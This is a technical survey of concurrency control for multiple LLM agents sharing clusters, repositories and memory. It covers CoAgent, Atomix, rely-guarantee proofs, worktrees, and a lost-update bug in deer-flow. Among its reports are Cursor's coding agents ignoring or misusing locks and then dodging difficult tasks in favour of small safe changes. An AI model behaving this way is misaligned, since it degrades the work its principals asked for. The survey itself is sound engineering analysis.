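Databases usually enforce serializability in one of two ways. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock before reading an object and an exclusive lock before changing it. In the usual version, it keeps every lock until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same object, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock of either kind on that object.

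Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case under this protocol, using a different clock from the table above. Both agents began by reading widely, so both held many shared locks. B then needed to add a deployment to the set A had listed, and A needed to change geo, which B had read, so each waited for the other. After about 16 seconds a deadlock detector aborted B, and A made its repairs. B started again, waited for A to finish, and redid all its work. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds it took to run the agents one after the other.

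Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks. An agent records what it reads and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone else has changed what it read. If nothing has changed, the system installs the agent's changes. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the agent. This is the compare-and-set loop applied to an entire task. In the replay, B had inspected the whole cluster at the start, so each of A's three repairs invalidated something B had read. B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

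Both protocols suit transactions that last milliseconds. An agent's inference can take minutes, so the agent may hold a lock for that long or lose that much work to one conflict. Agents also tend to search whole repositories and list whole clusters, which makes conflicts more likely.

Khan found similar waste in a separate test of two runtimes with real models. One runtime used locks and refused conflicting operations instead of making them wait. The other used snapshot isolation, which checks a writing agent's reads when it commits. When one agent edited and another reviewed, both runtimes discarded the reviewer's commit in every session, after the model call had run.

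An agent debugging a live cluster has to apply a change to see whether it works, so the change can't wait in a private buffer. Locking removes the need for a buffer, but breaking a deadlock means rolling back one agent's changes, and Kubernetes has no general way to undo everything a running program has done. Some actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, may be impossible to undo.

### An order fixed at launch

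CoAgent lets the agents run at the same time but sets in advance the serial order that the result should match. If A has rank 1 and B has rank 2, the result should be the same as if A had finished before B started. CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools and applies three rules.

CoAgent filters reads so that an agent sees its own changes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked ones. If B has already created the canary when A lists the deployments, the canary doesn't appear in A's list. CoAgent can answer such a read from a stored copy, from a recorded earlier result, or by temporarily undoing the higher-ranked agent's changes.

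**Writes take effect immediately.** CoAgent also records each object's writes in rank order, because writes may arrive out of order. Say a deployment has 10 copies, B doubles the number to 20, and A then adds 5. The serial result, with A before B, is 30, but adding 5 to the current number gives 25. CoAgent undoes B's change, applies A's to get 15, and notifies B, which can double the number again. If B had instead set the number to 20 regardless of the old value, CoAgent would record A's late change but not apply it to the live deployment.

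**Notifications go only from lower ranks to higher ones.** If A changes something B has already read, CoAgent adds the new value to B's context before B's next model call. B's model decides whether the change matters and what to repair.

CoAgent undoes a write by running an inverse action, which it prepares before the write happens. Each tool has one part that saves what the inverse will need, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves its structure and rows. Some actions, such as sending external mail or making a payment, have no inverse. CoAgent doesn't allow these until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

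In the canary replay, A replaced geo's image at 15.7 seconds and CoAgent notified B. B read the image again, decided that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change and kept the rest of its work. The whole run took 32.8 seconds.

### Why notifications go one way

It might seem simpler to notify every affected agent, whatever its rank. Lyu and colleagues show why this can run forever. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Suppose both start at 8:

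| Event | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| Both agents read 8 and write half of it | 4 | 4 |
| Both receive the new value and correct their answer | 2 | 2 |
| Both receive the new value and correct their answer | 1 | 1 |
| And so on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every correction makes the other agent's answer out of date, although running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have taken only two writes. With ranks, the first agent reads y as 8, sets x to 4 and receives no further updates. The second may start by setting y to 4, but it then learns that x is 4, changes y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as running the first agent and then the second.

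### Ten contended workloads

The main experiment used five office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark and five cluster repairs from AIOpsLab. For each, the researchers wrote a second task that would conflict with it. They ran every pair ten times under each protocol with the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, and counted a run as passing if its outcome matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

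| Protocol | Canary replay | Mean speed (serial = 1) | Mean token cost (serial = 1) | Deadlocks or aborts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s, good image | 1 | 1 | – |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s, bad image | about 1.5 | about 1 | – |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s, good image | 1.04 | above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s, good image | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
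| CoAgent | 32.8 s, good image | 1.4 | 1.15 | – |

Only 13% of the uncoordinated runs passed. Locking and optimistic control raised the pass rate sharply but lost nearly all the speed gained by running the agents concurrently. CoAgent kept most of that speed, and its pass rate was about 5% below that of the serial runs.

Every pair was designed to conflict, so these numbers measure how well the protocols handle conflicts, not how often conflicts occur. They also cover only two agents at a time. With twenty agents, a high-ranked one could receive many more notifications, and its model could misjudge any of them.

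### What remains proved if the model is arbitrary

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable in the chosen order once every agent has finished and no notification is waiting. It makes three assumptions about the agents:

- An agent that runs alone from a suitable starting state completes its task.
- An agent acts only through registered tools, which read and change only what they declare, and it deals with each notification before its next action.
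- A notified agent recognizes whether the change matters and rewrites exactly those actions that depended on the old value.

Ordinary code can enforce much of the second assumption, but the first and third depend on the model's competence. The third failed in 5 of the 100 CoAgent runs, where the agent received the notification but wrongly decided it didn't matter. The researchers expect stronger models to make this mistake less often. That would improve the pass rate, but the theorem still wouldn't hold for an arbitrary model.

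If B's model ignores every notification, A still repairs its three deployments, but the canary keeps the bad image, as in the uncoordinated run. The final state is wrong even though CoAgent delivered the right information.

Some of the guarantee doesn't need the third assumption. If the tools' declarations and inverses are correct, then whatever the models answer:

- Each object ends in the state produced by the writes that remain in its record, applied in rank order.
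- No agent's reads depend on a higher-ranked agent. The lowest-ranked agent therefore sees exactly what it would have seen alone.
- Two agents can't keep correcting each other forever, though a single agent may keep writing forever unless the scaffold limits its steps.
- An action without an inverse never runs before the lower-ranked agents have committed.

A higher-ranked agent's writes are no longer guaranteed to fit the values it should have read. This matters even for an arbitrary model, which could read the good image in a serial run and still answer with the bad one, because scaffolds contain checks. Suppose B's scaffold creates a canary only if the canary's image equals the one B read. In a serial run with A before B, the canary always matches geo, whatever either model answers. In the concurrent run, the check passes because it uses the old image, just as the flight agent's check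 used the old date.

When the notification arrives, the scaffold could repeat that check itself and undo the canary's creation if the check now fails. The model would then not need to judge whether the notification is relevant.

Someone also has to check the tools' declarations before a proof can rely on them. CoAgent can't let agents use an ordinary command line, because it couldn't determine what a command reads or changes. Where no suitable tool exists, a second language model agent, which may read the system but not change it, writes one and declares its reads, writes and inverse. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built a library of 25 tools, and the agents that used them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. But if this tool-writing model is also arbitrary, its declarations may be wrong, and even the four points above no longer follow.

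### Conditions that code can recheck

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, presents ATR, a system that uses conditions written by developers in place of the model's judgement of relevance. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can go ahead. If it falls to £50, or another worker has already issued the refund, ATR blocks it. A change to the customer's displayed name only requires an update to the text.

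In all 210,000 test runs, ATR gave the outcome that the developers had specified, but the runs repeated only 15 cases and involved no language model. A simpler system that starts again after any change would have discarded 84,000 still-valid actions, including refunds. ATR can fail when a dependency is missing. When the researchers randomly left out the one dependency that mattered in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed about 10% of all unsafe cases.

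The last check must be part of the action, as with compare-and-set. In one test, the refund limit changed between ATR's check and the refund. A database operation that rechecked only the order let all 100 refunds through, but one that also rechecked the limit stopped all 100.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further and treats the model as an untrusted source of proposals. Under its strict rule, a change can commit only if there is one moment at which everything the model was shown is still unchanged. Locks or similar protections then keep it unchanged until the commit is permanent. This gives a serial order for any model, provided the system captures all the inputs and everyone who changes them respects the protections. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. Repeated inference is likely to be the larger overhead, since the strict rule rejects a proposal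 after even an irrelevant change to the inputs. A weaker rule accepts any proposal that satisfies the current conditions, but does not guarantee that the model's original reasoning fits a serial order.

Mraz and colleagues agree that guarantees must come from deterministic software, but doubt that full serializability suits long tasks in which agents start other agents. They would define isolation separately for each kind of resource. In one of their coding tests, running the tasks in parallel broke dependencies that the plan had missed. A repaired plan that ran only the conflicting tasks in sequence succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as running every task in sequence. But that plan came from studying a failed run, so the test doesn't show that software can find the dependencies in advance.

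### When an inverse does not undo the harm

CoAgent's immediate writes rely on inverse actions, a method known in database work as compensation. An inverse can restore a setting, but it can't undo what happened while the setting was wrong. If a release had sent customers to the canary before B replaced its image, restoring the image would not have reversed their failed requests.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three ways in which compensation goes wrong:

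- The inverse is incomplete. An agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.
- The original action may never have happened. If a payment times out and the agent issues a refund without checking, it may refund money that nobody paid.
- Somebody has already reacted. An agent can withdraw an offer, but a supplier may have started work because of it.

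A safe inverse for the second case has to check whether the payment went through and refund it only if it did. No inverse helps with the third case, so the agent has to keep the offer private until it is sure.

Developers also can't rely on a tool's description to find out whether an inverse exists. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol's standard labels can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world, but no label describes how to reverse an action. Whoever connects the tool to CoAgent has to supply that information.

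### Atomix: delaying effects until they are safe

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold back effects where they can, instead of repairing everything afterwards. Atomix groups an agent's reads and actions into a transaction, usually one phase of reading, planning and writing. It treats actions in three ways:

- Actions with an inverse run immediately, and Atomix reverses them if the transaction fails.
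- Actions that can wait, such as writes to local files, run when the transaction commits.
- Actions that can't be undone, such as emails, also wait for the commit. Until then, the agent receives only a notice that the action is in a queue.

When all of a transaction's tool calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals it, so that nobody can add further reads or actions. Each transaction T has a logical time e(T), and each resource r has a marker called its frontier. T may commit only if

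frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change.

The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to a time e only after every transaction on r with an earlier time has committed or aborted. T therefore waits for earlier work on the same resources but not for unrelated work. Atomix then checks whether anything T read has changed. If so, it aborts and retries T.

In the canary case with A at time 1 and B at time 2, B creates the canary immediately, because Kubernetes can delete it again, but B can't commit until A has finished. A's repair changes geo, so B's earlier read is stale. Atomix deletes the canary, and B restarts its transaction, this time reading the good image. Atomix repeats work that CoAgent would mostly keep, but it doesn't need B's model to recognize the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues say they don't trust the agent to perform concurrency control.

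Four agents changed the same retail orders in a test of contention. Without coordination, about five conflicting changes per run broke the rules. With Atomix, none did in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow was equally safe but made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds, even with a very short simulated planning step. Optimistic control was also safe, but it rejected the stale writes.

In a test of irreversible actions, the researchers aborted 500 transactions that each included an email. Atomix sent none of the emails, while a system that relied on inverse actions sent 400. Two older methods also sent none, but needed more code for each tool.

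A third test made 30% of tool calls fail during retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, but with only 30 tasks per method, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The other six methods completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is clearer for emails, since replaying from checkpoints sent 200 of the 500 emails that should not have been sent.

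The guarantee holds for an arbitrary model only if the surrounding software is right. The researchers made deliberate mistakes in it and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Listing too few of the resources a tool uses | 66 rule violations |
| Giving an action the wrong type | 17 irreversible actions escaped |
| Leaving out an inverse | 35 irreversible actions escaped |
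| Raising a frontier too early | 200 commits in the wrong order |
| Listing too many resources | No violations, but less can run in parallel |

Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid transactions, and it committed none after the researchers added a check of their contents. If a transaction includes two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent. The prototype runs in a single process. Most of its contention tests used simulated planning, and a smaller set called GPT-4o-mini.

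Which steps share a transaction matters as much as any of these settings. If B reads geo's image in one transaction and creates the canary in the next, the second transaction contains no read of geo, so Atomix has no record that the canary depends on the bad image still in the model's context. If A repairs geo between the two, both of B's transactions still commit. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that Atomix leaves out facts carried in an agent's context. To close it, the scaffold has to put both steps in one transaction, or read geo's image again in the second and check that the canary matches.

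## Coding agents in one repository: a rely-guarantee proof

Coding agents often need a weaker property than serializability. It may be enough that their code still fits together when they finish, whatever order they worked in. To prove that, we have to state which changes each agent may make to the files and what the other agents may assume while they work.

### The renamed function

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that share a folder. Agent A reads `utils.py`, which defines the function `f_A`, and asks its model to write `main.py`, which will import that function. While A's model is working, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames the function.

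| Step | Function in utils.py | Import in main.py |
|---|---|---|
| A reads utils.py and calls its model | f_A | – |
| B renames the function | func_A | – |
| A writes main.py | func_A | f_A |

The program now fails because `main.py` imports a function that no longer exists. This could have happened even if the agents had taken turns. If A had finished first and B had then renamed the function without checking where it was used, the import would still have broken.

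Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency problems like this one. Their example is an illustration rather than a recorded run, but it's small enough to prove things about.

### Rely, guarantee and stability

Cliff Jones introduced the rely-guarantee method in the early 1980s. It lets us verify each component separately, using a specification with four parts:

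- The precondition P is what must be true when the component starts.
- The rely R is the set of changes that others may make while it runs.
- The guarantee G is the set of changes that the component itself may make.
- The postcondition Q is what will be true if it finishes.

P and Q describe single states. R and G are relations, or sets of pairs (s, s′), where s is the state before a change and s′ is the state after it.

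Every fact used between steps has to be stable. Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, define a fact S as stable under R if, for all s and s′,

S(s) and (s, s′) ∈ R together imply S(s′).

An atomic step meets its specification if its change belongs to G, it leads from P to Q when it runs alone, and both P and Q are stable under R. The rule for parallel composition then combines two components:

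If C₁ satisfies (P₁, R ∪ G₂, G₁, Q₁)
and C₂ satisfies (P₂, R ∪ G₁, G₂, Q₂),
then C₁ ‖ C₂ satisfies (P₁ ∧ P₂, R, G₁ ∪ G₂, Q₁ ∧ Q₂).

Here R contains the changes from outside the pair. Each component has to tolerate those changes and any that the other's guarantee allows. We never have to list the interleavings. For twenty agents, we need twenty separate proofs and 380 checks that one agent's guarantee fits another's rely.

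### Why separate files are not enough

Let the state s be the contents of all the files. Let E(s) be the set of functions that `utils.py` exports, and I(s) the set that `main.py` imports from it. We want to prove that every import works:

J(s): I(s) ⊆ E(s).

An obvious precaution is to give each agent its own file:

G_A = {(s, s′) : s and s′ differ at most in main.py}
G_B = {(s, s′) : s and s′ differ at most in utils.py}

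If nobody else edits the files, we can set R_A = G_B and R_B = G_A, so each agent's guarantee implies the other's rely. The proof still fails, because A needs the fact "`utils.py` exports `f_A`" to stay true from its read until its write. If two states s and s′ differ only in `utils.py`, the pair (s, s′) belongs to R_A. When E(s) = {f_A} and E(s′) = {func_A}, the fact is true in s and false in s′, so it isn't stable.

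Separate files stop the agents from overwriting each other, but they leave A knowing nothing useful about `utils.py` once its model call begins.

### The proof with stronger conditions

Suppose B may add functions to `utils.py` but not remove any, and A may not break a working import:

G_B = {(s, s′) : s and s′ differ at most in utils.py, and E(s) ⊆ E(s′)}
G_A = {(s, s′) : s and s′ differ at most in main.py, and J(s) implies J(s′)}

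As before, R_A = G_B and R_B = G_A. B can still introduce the name `func_A` if it keeps `f_A` as a second name for the same function, which takes one line in Python.

In the code below, `exports` and `imports` are ordinary functions that extract names from a file's text. Each comment gives the facts that hold after its line. J holds at the start because `main.py` doesn't import anything yet.

```
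Agent A
1  text = read("utils.py")            # J, exports(text) ⊆ E
2  new  = call_model(task, text)      # J, exports(text) ⊆ E
3  if imports(new) ⊆ exports(text):   # J, imports(new) ⊆ E
4      write("main.py", new)          # J
```

When A reads, exports(text) equals E(s). B may later break that equality by adding a function, but exports(text) ⊆ E(s) is stable because B's changes only make E larger. The model call on line 2 changes only `new`, which may now contain any text. Line 3 compares two of A's own variables. If the check succeeds, every function that `new` imports is in exports(text), and therefore in E(s).

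The write on line 4 changes only `main.py`, so E stays the same and I becomes imports(new). J is therefore true afterwards, and the change belongs to G_A. J is also stable under B's changes, because B never changes I or removes anything from E.

```
Agent B
1  old = read("utils.py")             # J, utils.py = old
2  new = call_model(task, old)        # J, utils.py = old
3  if exports(old) ⊆ exports(new):    # J, utils.py = old
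4      write("utils.py", new)         # J
```

A never changes `utils.py`, so B can use the stronger fact that the file still has exactly the contents B read. Line 3 therefore compares the new version with the current one, even though B's copy may be several minutes old. The write can only enlarge E, so it belongs to G_B and preserves J. A's changes preserve J by the definition of G_A.

The composition rule now applies, so if J is true at the start and nobody else edits the files, J is true when both agents finish. It's also true at every point in between, because every step preserves it. If B's model proposes a plain rename, line 3 rejects it, so `f_A` still exists when A writes its import.

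The comparison of guarantees with relies matters more once a third agent arrives. Suppose agent C also adds functions to `utils.py` and never removes any:

| Step | Functions in utils.py | Import in main.py |
|---|---|---|
| B reads utils.py | f_A | – |
| C adds g | f_A, g | – |
| A reads utils.py and writes main.py | f_A, g | g |
| B writes its version | f_A, func_A | g |

B's check passes because B's new version contains everything in its old copy. But the old copy lacks `g`, so the write deletes `g` even though all three agents tried only to add functions. The proof rules out this deletion in advance, because C's guarantee allows changes to `utils.py` that B's rely forbids.

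### Why a prompt cannot supply a guarantee

The proof depends on line 3 in each program. Suppose we delete that line from agent A and instead write "import only functions that exist" in the prompt. The call's return value is arbitrary, so `new` can still be any text. A may then write an import of a function that doesn't exist, so A no longer satisfies G_A.

The same reasoning applies to every agent. The changes that a proof has to allow are

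{(s, s′) : some answer from the model would make the scaffold change s into s′}.

A prompt affects how likely each answer is, but not this set. If the model is arbitrary, only the scaffold and the system it runs on can enforce a guarantee. Yang and colleagues write that prompts about concurrency offer "limited and brittle guarantees". Anthropic writes in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and that instructions in a prompt don't change what the program allows.

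Many scaffolds still ask the model to meet a condition without enforcing it in code. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. No code enforced 67% of the constraints that these systems placed in their requests to the model. The researchers also worked out what each call needed, using a description that left out the existing checks. By that standard, 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, but only 5.3% had all the constraints they needed. The study covers single calls rather than races between agents, so it doesn't measure how often unenforced conditions cause conflicts.

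Several mechanisms can enforce the relations in our proof:

| Mechanism | Relation it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to edit only main.py | A's changes leave every other file as it was | Routes that the permission doesn't cover |
| A wrapper that checks B's writes | E(s) ⊆ E(s′) | Any change that keeps the names |
| A lock on utils.py, held by A | Until A releases it, other agents' changes leave utils.py as it was | Other agents wait during A's model call |
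| Separate worktrees | Other agents' changes leave A's copy of the files as it was | The merged result |

Permissions are the easiest of these to get wrong. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that an agent can reach files through the built-in editing tools or through programs it starts from a shell. A rule that covers one route doesn't automatically cover the other, so an agent without permission to edit `utils.py` might still change it with a short Python script. An operating-system sandbox can block both routes. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe such limits as holding even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

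In the version control program Git, a worktree is a separate folder with its own copy of the project's files and its own branch, or line of development. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, when each session has its own worktree, edits in one session never touch the files in another. Every fact about an agent's own copy is therefore stable, so A could safely use "`utils.py` = text" throughout its call.

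Claude Code enforces part of this separation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Claude Code blocks edits to the original folder and shell commands that it can't verify will stay outside that folder. However, the worktrees share Git's own data. If a user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses "don't ask again", the approval usually applies in all the others too. The permissions are then also shared state, so one session can widen another's guarantee while a proof assumes that guarantee is fixed.

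### Experiments with worktrees and checked writes

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares enforcing separation between agents with only instructing them to stay separate. In the paper's system, CAID, a manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on one another, then assigns tasks to engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own worktree and tests its changes before the manager merges them. If the merge fails, that engineer resolves the conflict. In the comparison system, the engineers share one folder, and the manager gives them separate files and tells them not to interfere with one another.

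The main test was PaperBench, in which agents write the code for a published research paper and another model scores the result. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID scored 63.3% with two engineers, two engineers in a shared folder scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. Yang and colleagues list the 55.5% as "unisolated", but those engineers were told to keep apart. The 7.8-point gap is therefore between engineers whose separation was enforced and engineers who were only asked to keep apart.

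The evidence is only indirect, because the scores measure the finished code and not the number of conflicts. We can't tell how much of the gain came from preventing interference. CAID also cost about twice as much as the single agent on PaperBench and took slightly longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, found much less benefit from worktrees. Their system, STORM, keeps all the agents in one folder and gives each file a version number that increases with every write. It accepts a write only if, for every file g that the agent has read,

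version of g when the agent read it = current version of g.

This is a compare-and-set on everything the agent has read. After rejecting a write, STORM sends the agent the current text and a list of changed files. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent, so two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

Both teams also used Commit0-Lite, in which agents rebuild Python libraries and the score is the average share of tests passed. They used two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite:

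| Test | Single agent | Shared folder, instructions only | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 | – |
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, PaperBench | 68.7 | – | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |

The second team used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so only scores within a row are comparable. On Commit0-Lite, worktrees scored slightly lower in its tests than instructions alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that isolated engineers settle on incompatible designs and discover this only when they merge. STORM's large lead doesn't hold for every model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it beat worktrees on Commit0-Lite but averaged a few points below a single agent, although it passed more tests in total.

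STORM also doesn't guarantee J, because it checks that agents act on current information but doesn't check what they write. It would catch the race in the original example, because A read `utils.py` before B changed it. But if A writes `main.py` first and B has read only `utils.py`, nothing B has read has changed, so STORM accepts B's rename and the import breaks.

### Locks in two large projects

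Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have both described much larger groups of agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler able to build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the project. To claim a task, it added a text file with the task's name to a shared directory called `current_tasks`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. By default, Git accepts an upload to a branch only if it builds on the branch's latest version, which makes the upload a kind of compare-and-set.

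This lock covers task names, not file contents, so it enforces the relation "no two agents hold the same task". Agents with different tasks could still edit the same code, and merge conflicts were frequent. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs.

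Cursor had more trouble with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents that coordinated through a shared file. They held its lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help.

These agents decided when to lock and unlock, so the lock did not enforce a relation. A tool that took the lock before every write and released it afterwards would have enforced one. Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor eventually used planning agents to divide up the work and gave each worker its own copy of the code.

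The later system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour at its peak. Lin found that requiring every commit to be correct slowed everything down, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error. The team accepted a low, steady error rate instead, and Lin suggests keeping a separate "green" branch, on which an agent repairs a snapshot before each release. J may then be false on the working branch, so no agent there can rely on it. J could still hold on the green branch if ordinary code checks it before publishing each snapshot.

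Neither account includes a controlled comparison of the same project with and without locks. Cursor's switch to optimistic control comes closest, but Lin gives no figures for how the agents performed afterward. The two accounts are good evidence of how these mechanisms fail but much weaker evidence of how much they help.

### What mover logic adds

Rely-guarantee proofs need a stable fact after every step, even in the middle of a function. Flanagan and Freund show the problem with a function `add(n)` that takes a lock, adds n to a shared counter x and releases the lock. The natural postcondition, that x has grown by n, isn't stable because another thread may change x as soon as the lock is free. Without assumptions about the callers, the function's stable postcondition is just "true", which gives them no information. The programmer could instead build a caller's rule, such as "x is always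 even", into the function, but a caller with a different rule would then need a new proof of the function.

Mover logic combines rely-guarantee reasoning with Lipton reduction. It first checks that the steps of `add` fit the pattern for an atomic block. The function can then keep its natural postcondition, and facts have to be stable only at the yields between atomic blocks, not inside them. The guarantee describes only the block's total effect, so a function may temporarily break a rule if the rule holds again by the end of the block.

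This makes it possible to allow a real rename:

```
rename(old, new):
    acquire(repo)
    replace old with new in utils.py    # J may be false here
    replace old with new in main.py     # J is true again
    release(repo)
```

Between the two replacements, `main.py` may import a function that doesn't exist. An ordinary rely-guarantee proof has to account for that state, for example by weakening J to "if nobody holds the lock, every import works". In mover logic, if every agent takes the lock before reading or writing these files, each replacement is a both-mover, so the whole function is one atomic step that preserves J.

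Agent A can no longer rely on `f_A` keeping its name, so it has to check the current file when it writes:

```
1  acquire(repo)
2  text = read("utils.py")
3  release(repo)
4  new = call_model(task, text)
5  yield                               # only J has to be stable
6  acquire(repo)
7  if imports(new) ⊆ exports(read("utils.py")):
8      write("main.py", new)
9  release(repo)
```

A holds the lock only briefly, and never during the model call. If B renames the function during that call, line 7 rejects A's import of `f_A`, and A has to call its model again. If A writes first, B's rename also updates `main.py`. The import works in both cases. Under the earlier proof, A never had to repeat a call because of B's changes, but B could never remove the old name.

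Flanagan and Freund prove that a program verified in mover logic never fails an assertion, provided that each thread's guarantee implies every other thread's rely and the declared mover types are correct.

### Merges that succeed but break the program

In separate worktrees, A's branch contains a new `main.py` and the old `utils.py`, so its import works. B's branch contains the renamed function and no import, so J is true there too. Git compares the text of the two branches, finds changes to different files and merges them without a conflict. The merged program imports `f_A` from a file that now exports only `func_A`.

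J can therefore be true on both branches and false after the merge, so the scaffold must check the merged version. The branch must also stay unchanged between that check and publication, or another merge could invalidate the result. In CAID, engineers run their tests before the manager merges their work, so a clean merge can produce a combination that no engineer has tested.

More powerful merging software doesn't remove the problem. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) let agents edit files through a data structure that merges simultaneous edits automatically, and concluded that coordination mattered more than the merging method. Yang and colleagues point out that such structures ensure that all copies end up the same, but not that the result is correct.

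J is also a weak property. It would hold even if A's model replaced `main.py` with an empty file. It covers only imports that the `imports` function can find, and that function can miss an import when a Python program constructs the function's name while running. Above all, J concerns names, not behavior. If B swaps the order of two arguments in `f_A`, E doesn't change and the import still works, but A's call may return the wrong number.

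A stronger condition could include each function's arguments and their types, which would catch many changes but not a swap of two numeric arguments. *AECP* (2026) presents a protocol that compares each agent's code with the interface commitments that other agents' code relies on. This is close to checking B's guarantee against A's rely, although it can't protect an assumption that nobody has recorded. Tests can catch some of the remaining errors. Carlini added automatic tests to stop new commits from breaking existing code, but new features and fixes still frequently broke it near the end of the project.

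No program can decide in every case whether two versions of a function behave the same. A cautious scaffold can avoid the question by refusing any change to the text of a function that another agent is relying on. The fact "The text of `f_A` is what A read" is then stable, but the scaffold will also refuse many harmless improvements. To also protect the function's behavior, the rule must cover everything that `f_A` calls, which may be much of the code in a large repository.

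## A lost update in deer-flow and machine-checked ways to prevent it

Agents in the same application often share memory as well as files. In deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, part of that memory disappeared without an error message. Khan reproduced the bug and built verified software to prevent several such failures.

### The to-do list that vanished

deer-flow uses LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. The nodes share a state record, and each node returns updates to some of its keys. The key `todos` holds the agent's to-do list. According to a bug report from May 2026, the list was visible while the agent worked but vanished when the run finished.

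The project's own regression test shows how. `None` is Python's word for "no value":

| Event | Update to todos | todos afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a plan | Two tasks | Two tasks |
| A later node updates the state | None | None |

A LangGraph key can have a reducer, a function that combines the old value with an update. Without one, the update simply replaces the old value. DeerFlow's *Thread State* lists no reducer for `todos`, whereas `artifacts`, a list of files, has one that ignores an update of `None`. A similar rule would protect the to-do list:

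```
def update_todos(old, new):
    if new is None:
        return old       # nothing to change
    return new           # replace the list
```

When Khan ran the test with deer-flow's own reducer, both tasks survived. In the application, however, the reducer broke plan mode, because LangChain's to-do list component declares the same key with a different type. Removing the reducer brings the original bug back, so deer-flow and LangChain's component have to declare the key the same way.

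Khan calls this a lost update, but it can happen without a race. The tasks disappear even if the nodes run one after another, whether or not the later node has read the list. Locking the state or making every model call instantaneous wouldn't prevent the loss. In the seat example, by contrast, the failure occurred only if the agents overlapped.

Khan produced that other kind of loss in Letta, a system that gives agents persistent memory. Four agents shared a plan stored in one block of text, and each had to read it and append its next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, so an average of one per round survived.

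### What LangGraph's reducers protect

LangGraph can run several nodes in parallel during one step. If two of them update a key that has no reducer, LangGraph stops with an error. This check can be too strict, as in the forum thread *Deep Agents*, where a developer gets the error for an identifier that never changes. Khan found the error message in issues or pull requests from 34 outside projects, but a search like this can't find updates that were lost without an error.

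Adding a reducer removes the error, but the result depends on the reducer. If two parallel nodes each submit a complete list, the replacing rule above keeps only one list and the developer gets no warning.

An appending reducer keeps both updates. Khan proved, for a model of LangGraph's update rule, that a key with this reducer always contains its initial value followed by every update. Appending suits a log, but not all data. *operator.add reducer causes exponential duplication in Annotated List state fields* describes a list that held seven entries for three sources after three queries, because old entries kept getting added again. A to-do list would have a similar problem if marking a task as complete appended a second copy of it.

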